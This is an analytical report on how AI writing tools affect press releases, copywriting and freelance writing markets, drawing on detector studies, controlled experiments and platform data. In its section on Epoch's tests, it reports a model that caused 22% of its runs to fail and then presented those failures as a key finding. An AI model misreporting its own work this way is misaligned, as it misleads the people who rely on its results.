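*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. It estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 16.4% of the text on PR Newswire by December 2023, and that this share then stayed level until September 2024. On Newswire, the estimated share peaked at 24.3% and also levelled off. The estimate for United Nations press releases also rose quickly at first, reaching 10.1% in the third quarter of 2023, then rose more slowly to 13.7% a year later.

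These percentages are not directly comparable with Pangram's, because Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences and Pangram counted releases. Pangram's 48% includes releases with only one AI paragraph. If the average flagged release was about half AI-written, as the median one was, then AI wrote roughly 25% of the text across all releases.

The same conversion turns Pangram's 22% for August 2025 into about 11% of the text, which is less than Liang and colleagues found on the same service a year earlier. AI use probably didn't fall over that year, so at least one of the methods must be inaccurate. Aerts argues that the earlier study overestimated AI use, and Pangram rescanned its PR Newswire releases to make the comparison. The two sources also differ on the trend. Liang and colleagues thought an apparent plateau might mean that adoption had reached saturation or that newer models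 had become harder to detect, but Pangram's data show rapid growth after it.

### How detectors work and where they fail

Liang and colleagues estimated the AI-generated share of a whole collection of text rather than judging single releases. They compared how often words appear in text from before ChatGPT and in text they generated with a model, then worked out which mixture of the two best matched a new collection. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new collection, the AI share is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. The actual method combines the evidence from many words.

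Liang and colleagues tested their method on text with a known share of AI writing. On PR Newswire text, it estimated 2.9% when the true share was zero and 18.0% when the true share was 15%. If the error was similar in the real data, their 16.4% should be closer to 13%. The method can also underestimate, by an amount that is harder to measure, because it can't reliably detect AI text that someone has heavily edited. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their results as a lower bound.

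Pangram's software instead classifies each document. Such classifiers learn from examples of human and AI writing and can be wrong about an individual text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which used a version of Pangram's software on 490,000 web pages, cautions that detectors mistake human writing for AI writing and AI writing for human writing, though patterns emerge across very large collections. Liang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which detectors mistook non-native English speakers' writing for AI text.

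False alarms alone cannot explain a result as high as 48%. If the software wrongly flagged 3% of human-written releases and missed no AI text, the true share would still be about 46%. The "mixed" category is a bigger problem because it may include both a release that a press officer wrote before asking ChatGPT to smooth two paragraphs and one that ChatGPT drafted in full before the press officer changed the quotations.

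Pangram also has a commercial interest in high estimates, because customers have more reason to buy its software if AI text seems widespread. Aerts wrote the article for the company, and it criticizes Liang and colleagues, whose competing method anyone can use for free. Pangram's lower estimates for the earlier period suggest that it isn't simply inflating the numbers. Still, a researcher with no stake in detection software would need to repeat the scan before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

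AI News Audit (2025) ran Pangram's software on 186,507 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025, and the software flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The figure for press releases that August was 22%. Even with some error in both figures, companies seem to have adopted AI for their announcements faster than newspapers did for their articles.

### Why AI text is not evidence of lost work

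Press officers often use AI tools themselves. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) reports on a survey of nearly 1,000 people in the field, more than half of whom used AI for press releases. If they keep their jobs and their pay, AI is doing some of their work without displacing them.

Other releases might never have existed without AI. Suppose people write 100 releases a month for the companies on a newswire, and a marketing firm then adds 90 AI-generated ones for local shops that had never issued any. The AI share rises from zero to 47%, but the writers have as much work as before. HelloNation's output may partly be of this kind, though some of those shops might otherwise have hired a local copywriter.

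Writers can also lose work without any rise in detectable AI text. A company might drop its PR agency because its own staff can now draft releases with ChatGPT, and the staff might edit those drafts so heavily that no detector flags them. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to know who wrote a company's releases before and after it adopted AI, and what it paid them.

The chatbot data have a similar gap. BLS notes that its two observed measures don't show whether people in an occupation used AI on the job. When someone asked Copilot for a eulogy in 2024, the conversation could raise the score for writers whether the person would otherwise have hired a speechwriter or written it themselves, but a writer would have lost money only in the first case. Anthropic compared its scores with employment data and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed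 workers, but unemployment figures would not reflect the loss of a single commission.

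## Experiments comparing writers with and without AI

Usage data show only that people give writing tasks to AI, while experiments can measure how much time this saves and how good the text is. Researchers give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves' work. Because the choice is random, the halves should be much alike in other ways, so a large difference in their results very probably comes from the AI.

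### Short workplace texts

The best-known of these experiments ran in January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. About 42% were managers, 16% grant writers and 10% marketers, and the rest were consultants, data analysts and human resources staff.

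Each participant did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, the researchers had half the participants sign up for ChatGPT and told them they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the same extra step. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality. Three experienced people from the participant's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from.

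People who weren't given access to ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average to do the second task. Those given access took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and their average grade was about 18% higher, at 4.5 instead of 3.8. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of the people given access didn't use it and 10–20% of those not given access used it anyway.

Weaker writers gained the most in quality. People with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points with ChatGPT, while those with high grades stayed at the same level. Both groups saved about ten minutes. A writer who beat another by two points on the first task could expect to lead by about 0.8 points on the second without ChatGPT, but by only 0.3 points with it.

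The gap narrowed largely because people handed in text from the same software. A third of the group with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of their changes were superficial. Longer editing did not lead to higher grades. Noy and Zhang also gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, and it scored as well as the texts participants had produced with its help.

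For writers who sell routine text, that last result is more worrying than the 40%. By these graders' standards, a client who already had the facts could have gotten an equally good text by typing them into ChatGPT instead of hiring a professional. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which was much weaker than current models.

However, the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because all the necessary information fitted into a short prompt and the graders did not check facts. Noy and Zhang considered testing accuracy, but decided that checking every claim in an open-ended research task would cost too much. They expected smaller time savings in real jobs.

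Their follow-up surveys suggest part of the reason. Two weeks later, 34% of those given access to ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. About a third of those not using it said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers, products or company. Newer chatbots can get some of this information by searching the web and reading files, but only if somebody has written it down.

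### Advertisements shown to real audiences

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) collected ratings of advertisements and also ran some of them on the social media platform X, because a high rating from a panel does not prove that a text will sell anything.

In one experiment, researchers analysed the work of 2,234 Americans who made ads for a think tank's annual report. Participants had 40 minutes to produce as many ads as they could, each with a picture and a few lines of text. Each participant was randomly paired with either another participant or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit an ad. Another 1,168 people then rated the ads.

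| Outcome | People with an AI partner, compared with people with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Text rating (out of 7) | 0.32 points higher |
| Picture rating (out of 7) | 0.14 points lower |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Messages to the partner | 56% more |
| Clicks per view on X | No significant difference |
| Cost per click on X | No significant difference |

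Each person in a human pair submitted about four ads, while each person working with AI submitted about six. At those rates, producing 24 ads would take six people working in pairs or four people working with AI. A manager could see this as a reason to cut the team by a third.

But the experiment had no group of people working alone. Both members of a human pair had to approve each ad, and they spent some of their 40 minutes on small talk and negotiation. A freelance copywriter who drafts alone has no partner to consult. Part of the 50% gain, and conceivably all of it, could come from not having to agree with a colleague.

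For the test on X, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads for 20 days in early 2025. X showed them 4.9 million times, and users clicked 7,546 times. Ads made with AI got an estimated 1% fewer clicks per view than ads made without it, but the margin of error runs from roughly 6% fewer to 4% more, so the test did not detect a difference.

The better text may still have helped a little. Each additional point in an ad's text rating went with about 3.5% more clicks per view, so a gain of 0.32 points would mean about 1% more clicks. At the average click rate of 0.14%, an ad shown 100,000 times on X gets 140 clicks, and the better text would add one or two. A second ad-making experiment that tested ads on X, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), found that a text rating one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much ratings typically vary) went with 7% more clicks.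 The researchers didn't assign text quality at random in either experiment, so ads with good text could also have been better in other ways.

With effects this small, advertisers have little reason to pay extra for better text, whether a person or an AI writes it. But these effects come from short ads on a social network, where readers may notice the picture before the text. The result could be quite different for a sales letter or a long product page, which depends much more on its wording.

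The participants in Ju and Aral's experiment were a cross-section of the public, not professional copywriters. The results are therefore more informative about clients who write their own ads with AI, such as a shop owner using a chatbot, than about copywriters who adopt it. The experiment did not compare the participants' ads with professional ones, so it does not show what the shop owner gives up by not hiring a copywriter.

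People working with AI also wrote fewer of the words themselves and spent more effort telling their partner what to write. Participants who left more of the text to the AI got higher text ratings, but their ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral measured this similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating its distance from the group's average. They did not test whether the similarity harms advertisers. If it does, the harm would probably appear once several competitors use the same model to write their ads, and one of them could then pay a copywriter to make its ads sound different.

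These averages also hide differences between people. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, extraverted participants made worse ads when their AI partner had a conscientious personality. A company that buys one chatbot for its whole marketing department may therefore find that it helps some employees more than others.

### AI working alone

In both experiments above, a person chose what to submit. Other tests evaluate the finished product after giving AI a complete assignment, which comes closer to showing whether an employer could do without the worker.

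In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from graphic design to short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low,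 so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that an editor who checked only the prose would have missed.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored nearly the same on Epoch's general index of AI ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model's review of its own draft is a poor substitute for an editor's.

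If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. The choice of tasks also partly explains why there were no passes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is substitution, but a test can't measure it if researchers drop each task once AI has mastered it.

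Some failures had little to do with writing. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which a researcher asked ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent, to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. It transferred part of the text but messed up the footnotes. The researcher put the chance that AI could complete the transfer at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. Communications staff do many similar chores, so a person may still have to finish the work even if a model writes well.

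Longer projects are even harder for AI. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a test called AA-Briefcase from projects that would take an office worker several weeks, with information spread across thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

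A model can score well on individual criteria and still complete few tasks. If a task has ten criteria and a model has a 70% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about 3% of the time. With a 90% chance on each criterion, it will complete 35% of tasks, and with a 95% chance, 60%. Real criteria are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that the share of work an employer can hand over without checking might stay close to zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

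In 2023, GPT-3.5 could write a press release that satisfied professional graders, yet in 2026 far better models fail at Epoch's research reports. Most of the difference is due to the tasks, since Noy and Zhang put everything the writer needed into the assignment, while Epoch's models had to gather context and decide what mattered. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify tasks in a similar way, by how much knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is, and how much they depend on other tasks. A product description based on a specification sheet is simple in all these respects, unlike a press release about a factory accident, even if the two are the same length.

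The standard also differs. Epoch asked whether it would publish the work under its own name, and its readers include specialists who would notice errors. Someone buying forty product descriptions may accept text that a research group would send back, so a model that fails Epoch's test could still replace a copywriter on that job.

### From a faster task to a smaller staff

More than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were smaller in workplaces (15–30%) than in controlled trials (20–60%). One likely reason is that drafting is only one stage of most assignments.

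ChatGPT saved 11 minutes of drafting in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but the share of a whole assignment this represents can differ greatly between two people who write the same kind of text. A press officer might spend 90 minutes interviewing a plant manager and checking figures, 27 minutes drafting a release, and an hour getting it past the lawyers and the chief executive. Saving 11 minutes would shorten that assignment by 6%, or by about 3% if the officer then needed five extra minutes to look for invented facts. A freelancer who receives a fact sheet and spends 27 minutes writing and five on emails would save 34%. The times in these examples are made up, except those for drafting.

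AI might also speed up the other stages, such as by finding figures in old reports or predicting what the lawyers will object to, but experiments on drafting do not measure this. They also measure the risk of errors poorly. A grader who notices a false statement may take off a point or two, which barely changes the average score. A listed company that publishes the same statement could face a lawsuit that costs more than years of faster drafting would save.

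Participants in these experiments also received their assignments from the researchers, whereas freelancers have to find clients. Graders did not know who wrote each text, which made the comparison fair, but clients often choose a writer because of past work or a recommendation. If AI raises weak writers nearly to the level of strong ones, a good reputation may bring in less money, at least for short, generic texts. Noy and Zhang measured grades but did not measure fees. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy depends on whether AI raises wages for lower-paid workers or for people who already earn a lot, which future research would have to determine.

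An advantage measured in an experiment may also disappear in the market. Half of the participants had access to ChatGPT and most of the other half worked without it, so the first group outperformed the second. When every copywriter has the same software, finishing in 16 minutes does not give any of them an advantage over the others.

Even a reliable estimate of the time saved does not determine how many people an employer keeps. Noy and Zhang asked whether advertising is best produced by one senior manager who gives ChatGPT general directions, or by ten junior advertisers who write careful prompts and edit the results. Either arrangement is consistent with a 40% saving, but the first would leave hardly any jobs for beginners. They thought demand for programming could grow greatly if it became cheaper, but were less sure about demand for advertising and communications.

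They also suggest that companies may order fewer messages even if AI improves the writing, an effect that a test of speed and quality cannot detect. Before ChatGPT, a well-written message showed that a company had put some human effort and thought into it, and customers may have valued it partly for that reason. If readers now assume that software wrote it, companies may benefit less from sending such messages.

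## What happened to freelance writing on online platforms

Online freelance platforms record each order, so their data can help show whether companies have stopped ordering text, which an experiment can't do. On a site such as Upwork, a client posts a job with a budget or an hourly rate, freelancers bid for it, and the client picks one. Researchers who obtain the records can count the jobs, the bids and often the payments.

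Changes also tend to appear on platforms sooner than on payrolls. A client can cut an order from ten blog posts to eight within a month, while a company that needs a fifth less writing has to cut whole jobs and may wait a year for somebody to leave. Much platform work also consists of stand-alone pieces, which AI can take over more easily than writing tied to a job's other tasks. A fall in platform work may therefore be an early sign for other writers, but it probably overstates what has happened to them so far.

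### A worked estimate

Most early studies treat OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment. Few clients or freelancers expected it, so most had little reason to change their behaviour beforehand. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in work that ChatGPT could do with the change in work that it couldn't.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, did this with a platform that serves more than 180 countries. Their comparison group was construction design, which they expected ChatGPT to affect very little. For one estimate, they counted the jobs clients filled each week from January 2022 to October 2023.

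Qiao and colleagues' estimate for professional and business writing amounts to 24% fewer filled jobs after ChatGPT than if the field had followed the same course as construction design. To illustrate with invented job counts, suppose clients filled 500 construction-design jobs a week before ChatGPT and 450 afterwards, a fall of 10%. The same fall would have taken business writing from 1,000 jobs a week to 900. If clients filled only 683, the shortfall is 217 out of 900, or 24%. Qiao and colleagues work with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. In the example, ln(683/1,000) − ln(450/500) = −0.276, which is their published coefficient, and e^(−0.276) is about 0.76, or 24% below 1.

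The estimate is right only if the two markets would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the markets followed the same trend before its release. Qiao and colleagues did this for translators and found no significant gap in the preceding months.

Construction design is still a questionable comparison group. Ten of the 13 markets in the study grew relative to it after ChatGPT's release, and filled photography jobs rose by 29%. ChatGPT seems unlikely to have increased demand for photographers, so a more likely explanation is that construction design was shrinking, perhaps because high interest rates held back building. If so, writing fell further than the study estimates.

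Comparing two of the other markets directly avoids this problem, because construction design drops out of the calculation. Relative to construction design, filled jobs rose by 6% in marketing, PR and brand strategy and fell by 24% in business writing. Filled jobs in business writing therefore fell by about 28% relative to those in marketing, PR and brand strategy (0.76 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 0.72). Marketing, PR and brand strategy jobs mostly involve planning and advice, so this is roughly the gap we would expect if clients were using AI for drafting and still paying people to decide what to communicate.

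Qiao and colleagues also built a model to explain why the same tool could help some freelancers and hurt others. In it, several identical freelancers compete for the same clients, and AI can do a share *a* of the work. AI lowers a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. It also lowers *S*(*a*), the highest price any client would pay, because some clients can now do the job themselves. Each freelancer's workload is then proportional to:

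*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*

The workload grows as long as better AI cuts the freelancer's costs by more than it cuts what clients will pay. If *c* is $40 and *S*(*a*) is 100 − 60*a*², the expression starts at 60, peaks at about 67 when AI can do a third of the work, returns to 60 when it can do two-thirds, and falls to 40 when it can do everything. Qiao and colleagues call the peak the "inflection point", and believe that writing and translation had already passed it when ChatGPT came out.

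The model implies that a market past its peak doesn't recover as AI improves. None of the 13 markets studied lost work after ChatGPT's release and then gained it after GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. But only three had lost work, so only those three could have contradicted the prediction. The model also assumes a fixed number of freelancers and leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create for them.

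### The first wave of studies

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. According to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*, they had data on 92,547 freelancers and found that writing jobs fell 2% and monthly earnings fell 5.2% within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) found a much larger effect in job posts. It estimated that posts for "automation-prone" work in writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for "manual-intensive" work. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* puts the fall for copywriters at more than 30%.

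Writers also had to compete harder for the jobs that remained. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used software to sort jobs into submarkets, then rated how exposed each one was to language models. In the exposed submarkets, job posts and freelancers' bids both fell, but bids fell less. If posts fall by 20% and bids by 10%, for example, each post attracts 12.5% more bids. Writers then have to submit more unpaid applications for every job they win, and counts of jobs and fees don't include this extra work.

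Teutloff and colleagues had the largest dataset, with more than 3 million posts from about a year either side of ChatGPT's release, according to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*. They found the steepest fall among jobs lasting one to three weeks. The later review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which shares two authors with that study, gives declines of 20–50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation.

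| Study | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | First months after ChatGPT | Freelancers in more and less exposed occupations | 2% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower monthly earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 to July 2023 | Automation-prone and manual-intensive posts | 21% fewer posts, over 30% fewer for copywriters |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2021 to August 2023 | More and less exposed submarkets | Fewer posts, more bids per post |
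| Qiao and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2023 | Business writing and construction design | 24% fewer filled jobs |
| Teutloff and colleagues | About a year either side of ChatGPT | Replaceable skills and their expected trend | 20–50% lower demand |

All of these data end around 2023, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't cover the effects of later models.

### Why the estimates differ

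The figures in the table run from 2% to 50%, largely because the researchers measured different things. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied individual freelancers, while Demirci and colleagues counted job posts. If posts fall by 30% and a quarter of freelancers stop working on the platform, those who stay lose only about 7% of their jobs on average. An average over active freelancers can therefore fall only slightly even when the market has shrunk a lot. And if many of the missing posts came from clients who rarely hired anyone, writers lost less work than the fall in posts suggests.

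Studies that cover only the first few months after ChatGPT's release miss clients who took a year to try it. Qiao and colleagues estimated the effects of ChatGPT's release and of GPT-4 separately, and found that business writers lost about as many jobs after GPT-4 as after ChatGPT. GPT-4 may have caused the second drop, but slow adoption of the original version would have produced much the same pattern.

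Averages over broad categories of work understate the effect on writing. The 21% fall in Demirci and colleagues' study is an average over writing and other automation-prone work, and the fall for writing alone was about one and a half times as large.

The comparison group can also exaggerate a loss. Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs and 100 video jobs, then move ten of the writing jobs to video. Writing has lost 10% of its posts, but a researcher who used video as the comparison group would report an 18% fall, because 90 is 18% less than 110. This error becomes more likely as clients shift their budgets between kinds of work, which may be happening on Upwork.

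The earnings figures for individual freelancers are the least reliable. Qiao and colleagues' coefficients imply that business writers' earnings fell by 32% and that earnings in marketing and PR rose by 249%. The second number is hard to believe. Most freelancers on the platform have no jobs in a typical month. Translators, for example, had one in only about 19% of the months in the data. The analysis uses the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to add a small amount to every figure first. A freelancer who goes from nothing to one $100 job then has an enormous proportional gain. I put little weight on these percentages, but the direction of the change is probably right.

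The counts of posts and filled jobs agree much more closely. Three research teams using different comparison groups found falls of about 24%, a little over 30%, and 20–50%. Together, these results suggest that freelance writing lost roughly a quarter to a third of its jobs in the first year, relative to other work on the platforms.

### Whether experience protected writers

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, reports that Hui, Reshef and Zhou found experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest, with suggestive evidence that they fared worst.

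Qiao and colleagues found something similar among translators. When they split the translators at the median number of jobs accepted before ChatGPT, the drop was more than three times as large in the busier half. Some of that gap may exist because translators who seldom got jobs had few to lose. Qiao and colleagues offer two other explanations. ChatGPT may translate so well that experience no longer wins much extra work, or experienced translators may have expected trouble and left.

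The first explanation fits the experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which ChatGPT brought weak writers' grades close to those of strong ones.

Outside writing, Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices fell in work that AI complements, such as some kinds of programming, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the evidence from this type of data mild. This is compatible with the finding on writing. AI reduces the value of experience in routine writing because it produces acceptable text for anyone. But in a software project, somebody still has to judge and assemble what the AI produces, and clients may prefer to pay an experienced person for that.

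Skilled freelancers had one advantage in that they could switch to other work. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers moved towards programming after ChatGPT's release, and that most of those who moved had better ratings and more revenue per bid. Programming jobs on the platform were worth $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs, and ChatGPT made it possible to write code with less training. Freelancers who moved earned more as a result, but they were stronger to begin with, so a weaker writer who made the same move might not do as well.

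Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) also studied how freelancers repositioned themselves, using millions of records from a leading platform, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Chin and colleagues' summary of the study says that freelancers with more exposure to AI moved away from their previous fields and bid on higher-value contracts, but that skills specific to one field limited how far they could move. For example, a copywriter who has written only product descriptions has less to offer in another category than one who knows how to plan a campaign and can bid for marketing work.

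Displacement is harder to estimate when writers change fields. A writer who switches to marketing strategy disappears from the writing figures but may earn as much as before. Writers who move into programming also face uncertain demand. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development lost more of its share of Upwork posts than any other category, while mobile development gained the most.

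### Upwork posts from 2023 to 2026

Those last figures come from the report that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, which extends the record well beyond the first wave. Chin and colleagues compared Upwork posts with 36,896 conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts. A language model sorted the conversations into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations and about 1.3% of the posts. For professional and business writing, the figures were 10.2% and 0.4%.

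From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Chin and colleagues don't give the size of the overall fall, but if it was 10%, for example, content-writing posts fell by more than 20%, in addition to any earlier losses in the months just after ChatGPT's release.

The decline then continued, at least as a share of the total:

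| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 1.11% | 1.31% | +0.20 | +18% |
| Digital marketing | 8.32% | 8.51% | +0.19 | +2% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

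Content writing started with a share of less than 2%, so a drop of half a percentage point in a year cut that share by almost a third.

These figures are shares of all posts, so the change in the number of posts in each category depends on how the total changed. If the total fell by 10% over the year, the number of content-writing posts fell by 38%. If the total rose by 45%, the number hardly changed. The number of marketing and PR posts grew unless the total fell by about 15% or more.

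The fall in content writing's share is far too large to be explained by the growth of mobile development, the category that grew most on the platform. That growth alone would have reduced every other category's share by only about 2%.

Upwork's separate category for sales and marketing copywriting is among neither the 15 largest gains nor the 15 largest losses, so its share fell by no more than about 0.09 points or rose by no more than about 0.04. A loss of 0.09 points could be serious for a small category. But the steep decline is in blog posts, articles and similar content, and it would be a mistake to apply the 31% figure to people who write advertisements.

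Editing and proofreading is also missing from both lists. It gained at most 0.04 points, while content writing lost 0.57. This is some evidence against the common suggestion that clients now draft with ChatGPT and hire writers to fix the result. If clients had simply relabelled their writing jobs as editing jobs, editing should have gained much of what content writing lost. But some clients may describe such work as marketing, or fix the text themselves.

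#### How well ChatGPT use predicts the losses

Chin and colleagues also tested whether clients were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT more generally. They calculated an "AI intensity" for each of 63 categories of work by dividing its share of ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2023. A value above 1 means the category made up a larger share of ChatGPT use than it had of Upwork posts. If people were using ChatGPT in place of freelancers, categories above 1 should have lost share on Upwork by late 2025, and those below 1 should have gained it.

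Of the 63 categories, 43 either lost share where people used ChatGPT heavily for that kind of work or gained share where they didn't. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use and 14 lost share without it. Chance alone would have produced about 32 matches, so the pattern is real but inconsistent.

The more recent figures include both exceptions. Customer service and technical support accounted for 6.5% of the ChatGPT conversations, but its share of Upwork posts rose slightly. Web development accounted for under 0.5% of conversations, and its share of posts fell by almost two percentage points. Clients may be building websites with specialised coding tools, which a sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations would miss.

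Content writing fits the substitution explanation better than most categories, but the data can't establish that ChatGPT caused its decline. Chin and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive and don't claim that either dataset represents the whole labour market. The ChatGPT sample also includes personal conversations, so some of its "content writing" could be text that nobody would have paid for, such as bedtime stories.

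Changes in web search are a serious alternative explanation for these years, because Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024. This objection applies less to the first wave of studies, because their data end earlier.

#### Larger projects, but little of the gain in writing

Chin and colleagues put more emphasis on growth. Projects that involve AI skills or tools are bigger but pay about the same per hour. Their fixed budgets are about 52% higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts work 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

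Writers seem to be getting a shrinking share of AI-related work. Between 2023 and 2025, AI-generated written content lost share among AI-related job posts, while video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation gained. Copywriters who can run a whole campaign may benefit, but those projects don't replace the work of other writers who used to sell product descriptions.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers, so both benefit if businesses believe that AI leads to larger freelance projects. The fall in content writing is more credible because it conflicts with that message. But the companies chose what to publish, and they left out the number of posts, the number of hires in each category and the fees that writers received.

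### Lower fees in Bangladesh

Counts of job posts miss writers who keep their clients but earn less from them. Interviews can show how that happens. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) is based on a Syracuse University researcher's interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Nine worked in marketing and writing, and the rest mostly in design or software.

Twenty-one of the 30 used AI in their own work, and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing freelance work. Most of the 16 expected it to replace other people, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks, or workers in another trade. One web developer thought that AI had been very bad for content writing but that demand for web work was still high.

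A freelancer who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing said that when she asks clients why an offer is so low, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too." This tactic can work even if the client doesn't use AI or is wrong about what it can do, as long as the freelancer believes the client might not hire her.

A 24-year-old student recalled an informal rule among the freelancers he knew that nobody should design a logo for under $5. People now charge $1 to $3. He mainly blamed newcomers who underbid, and then design templates and AI. He had moved from graphic design into academic writing to escape falling prices, though platform data give little reason to think writing was safer.

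Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up with the others, but once everyone works faster, clients expect to pay less for the same job. The interviews describe how individual freelancers lose this income when they negotiate with clients.

Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their fees. Hasan recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups, and 25 of the 30 participants were students, so the counts can't be applied to Bangladeshi freelancers in general. He presents the bind as a hypothesis that platforms could test by tracking what clients offer for the same task over time.

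Rajpal reports a related change from ongoing interviews with freelancers. Clients draft text with AI, notice that it sounds machine-written, and then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Correcting fluent text that contains errors can take as much skill as writing it, but clients tend to see it as lighter work. Translators went through the same change when machine translation improved. The interviews suggest that such jobs exist, but the small change in Upwork's editing category does not indicate a boom in them.

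### Russian freelancers and Russian vacancies

Russia has its own large platforms, so it offers a useful check on results that come mostly from international ones. *Злоба пера* (Ionina 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports on research at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow that found freelancers who work with text had become less active, while marketing and programming had seen no comparable decline. This resembles the pattern on Upwork, where writing lost share and marketing did not.

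In one of the university's surveys of freelancers, Strebkov (2024) questioned 778 people who found work through the platform Freelance.ru in spring 2024, and many were already using AI in their jobs. *Freelancers' Professional Activities under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence* (Strebkov, 2026) draws on surveys of the platform's users from 2024 and 2025. Surveys like these are likely to understate the damage because they reach people who are still on the platform and miss copywriters who gave up after losing all their clients.

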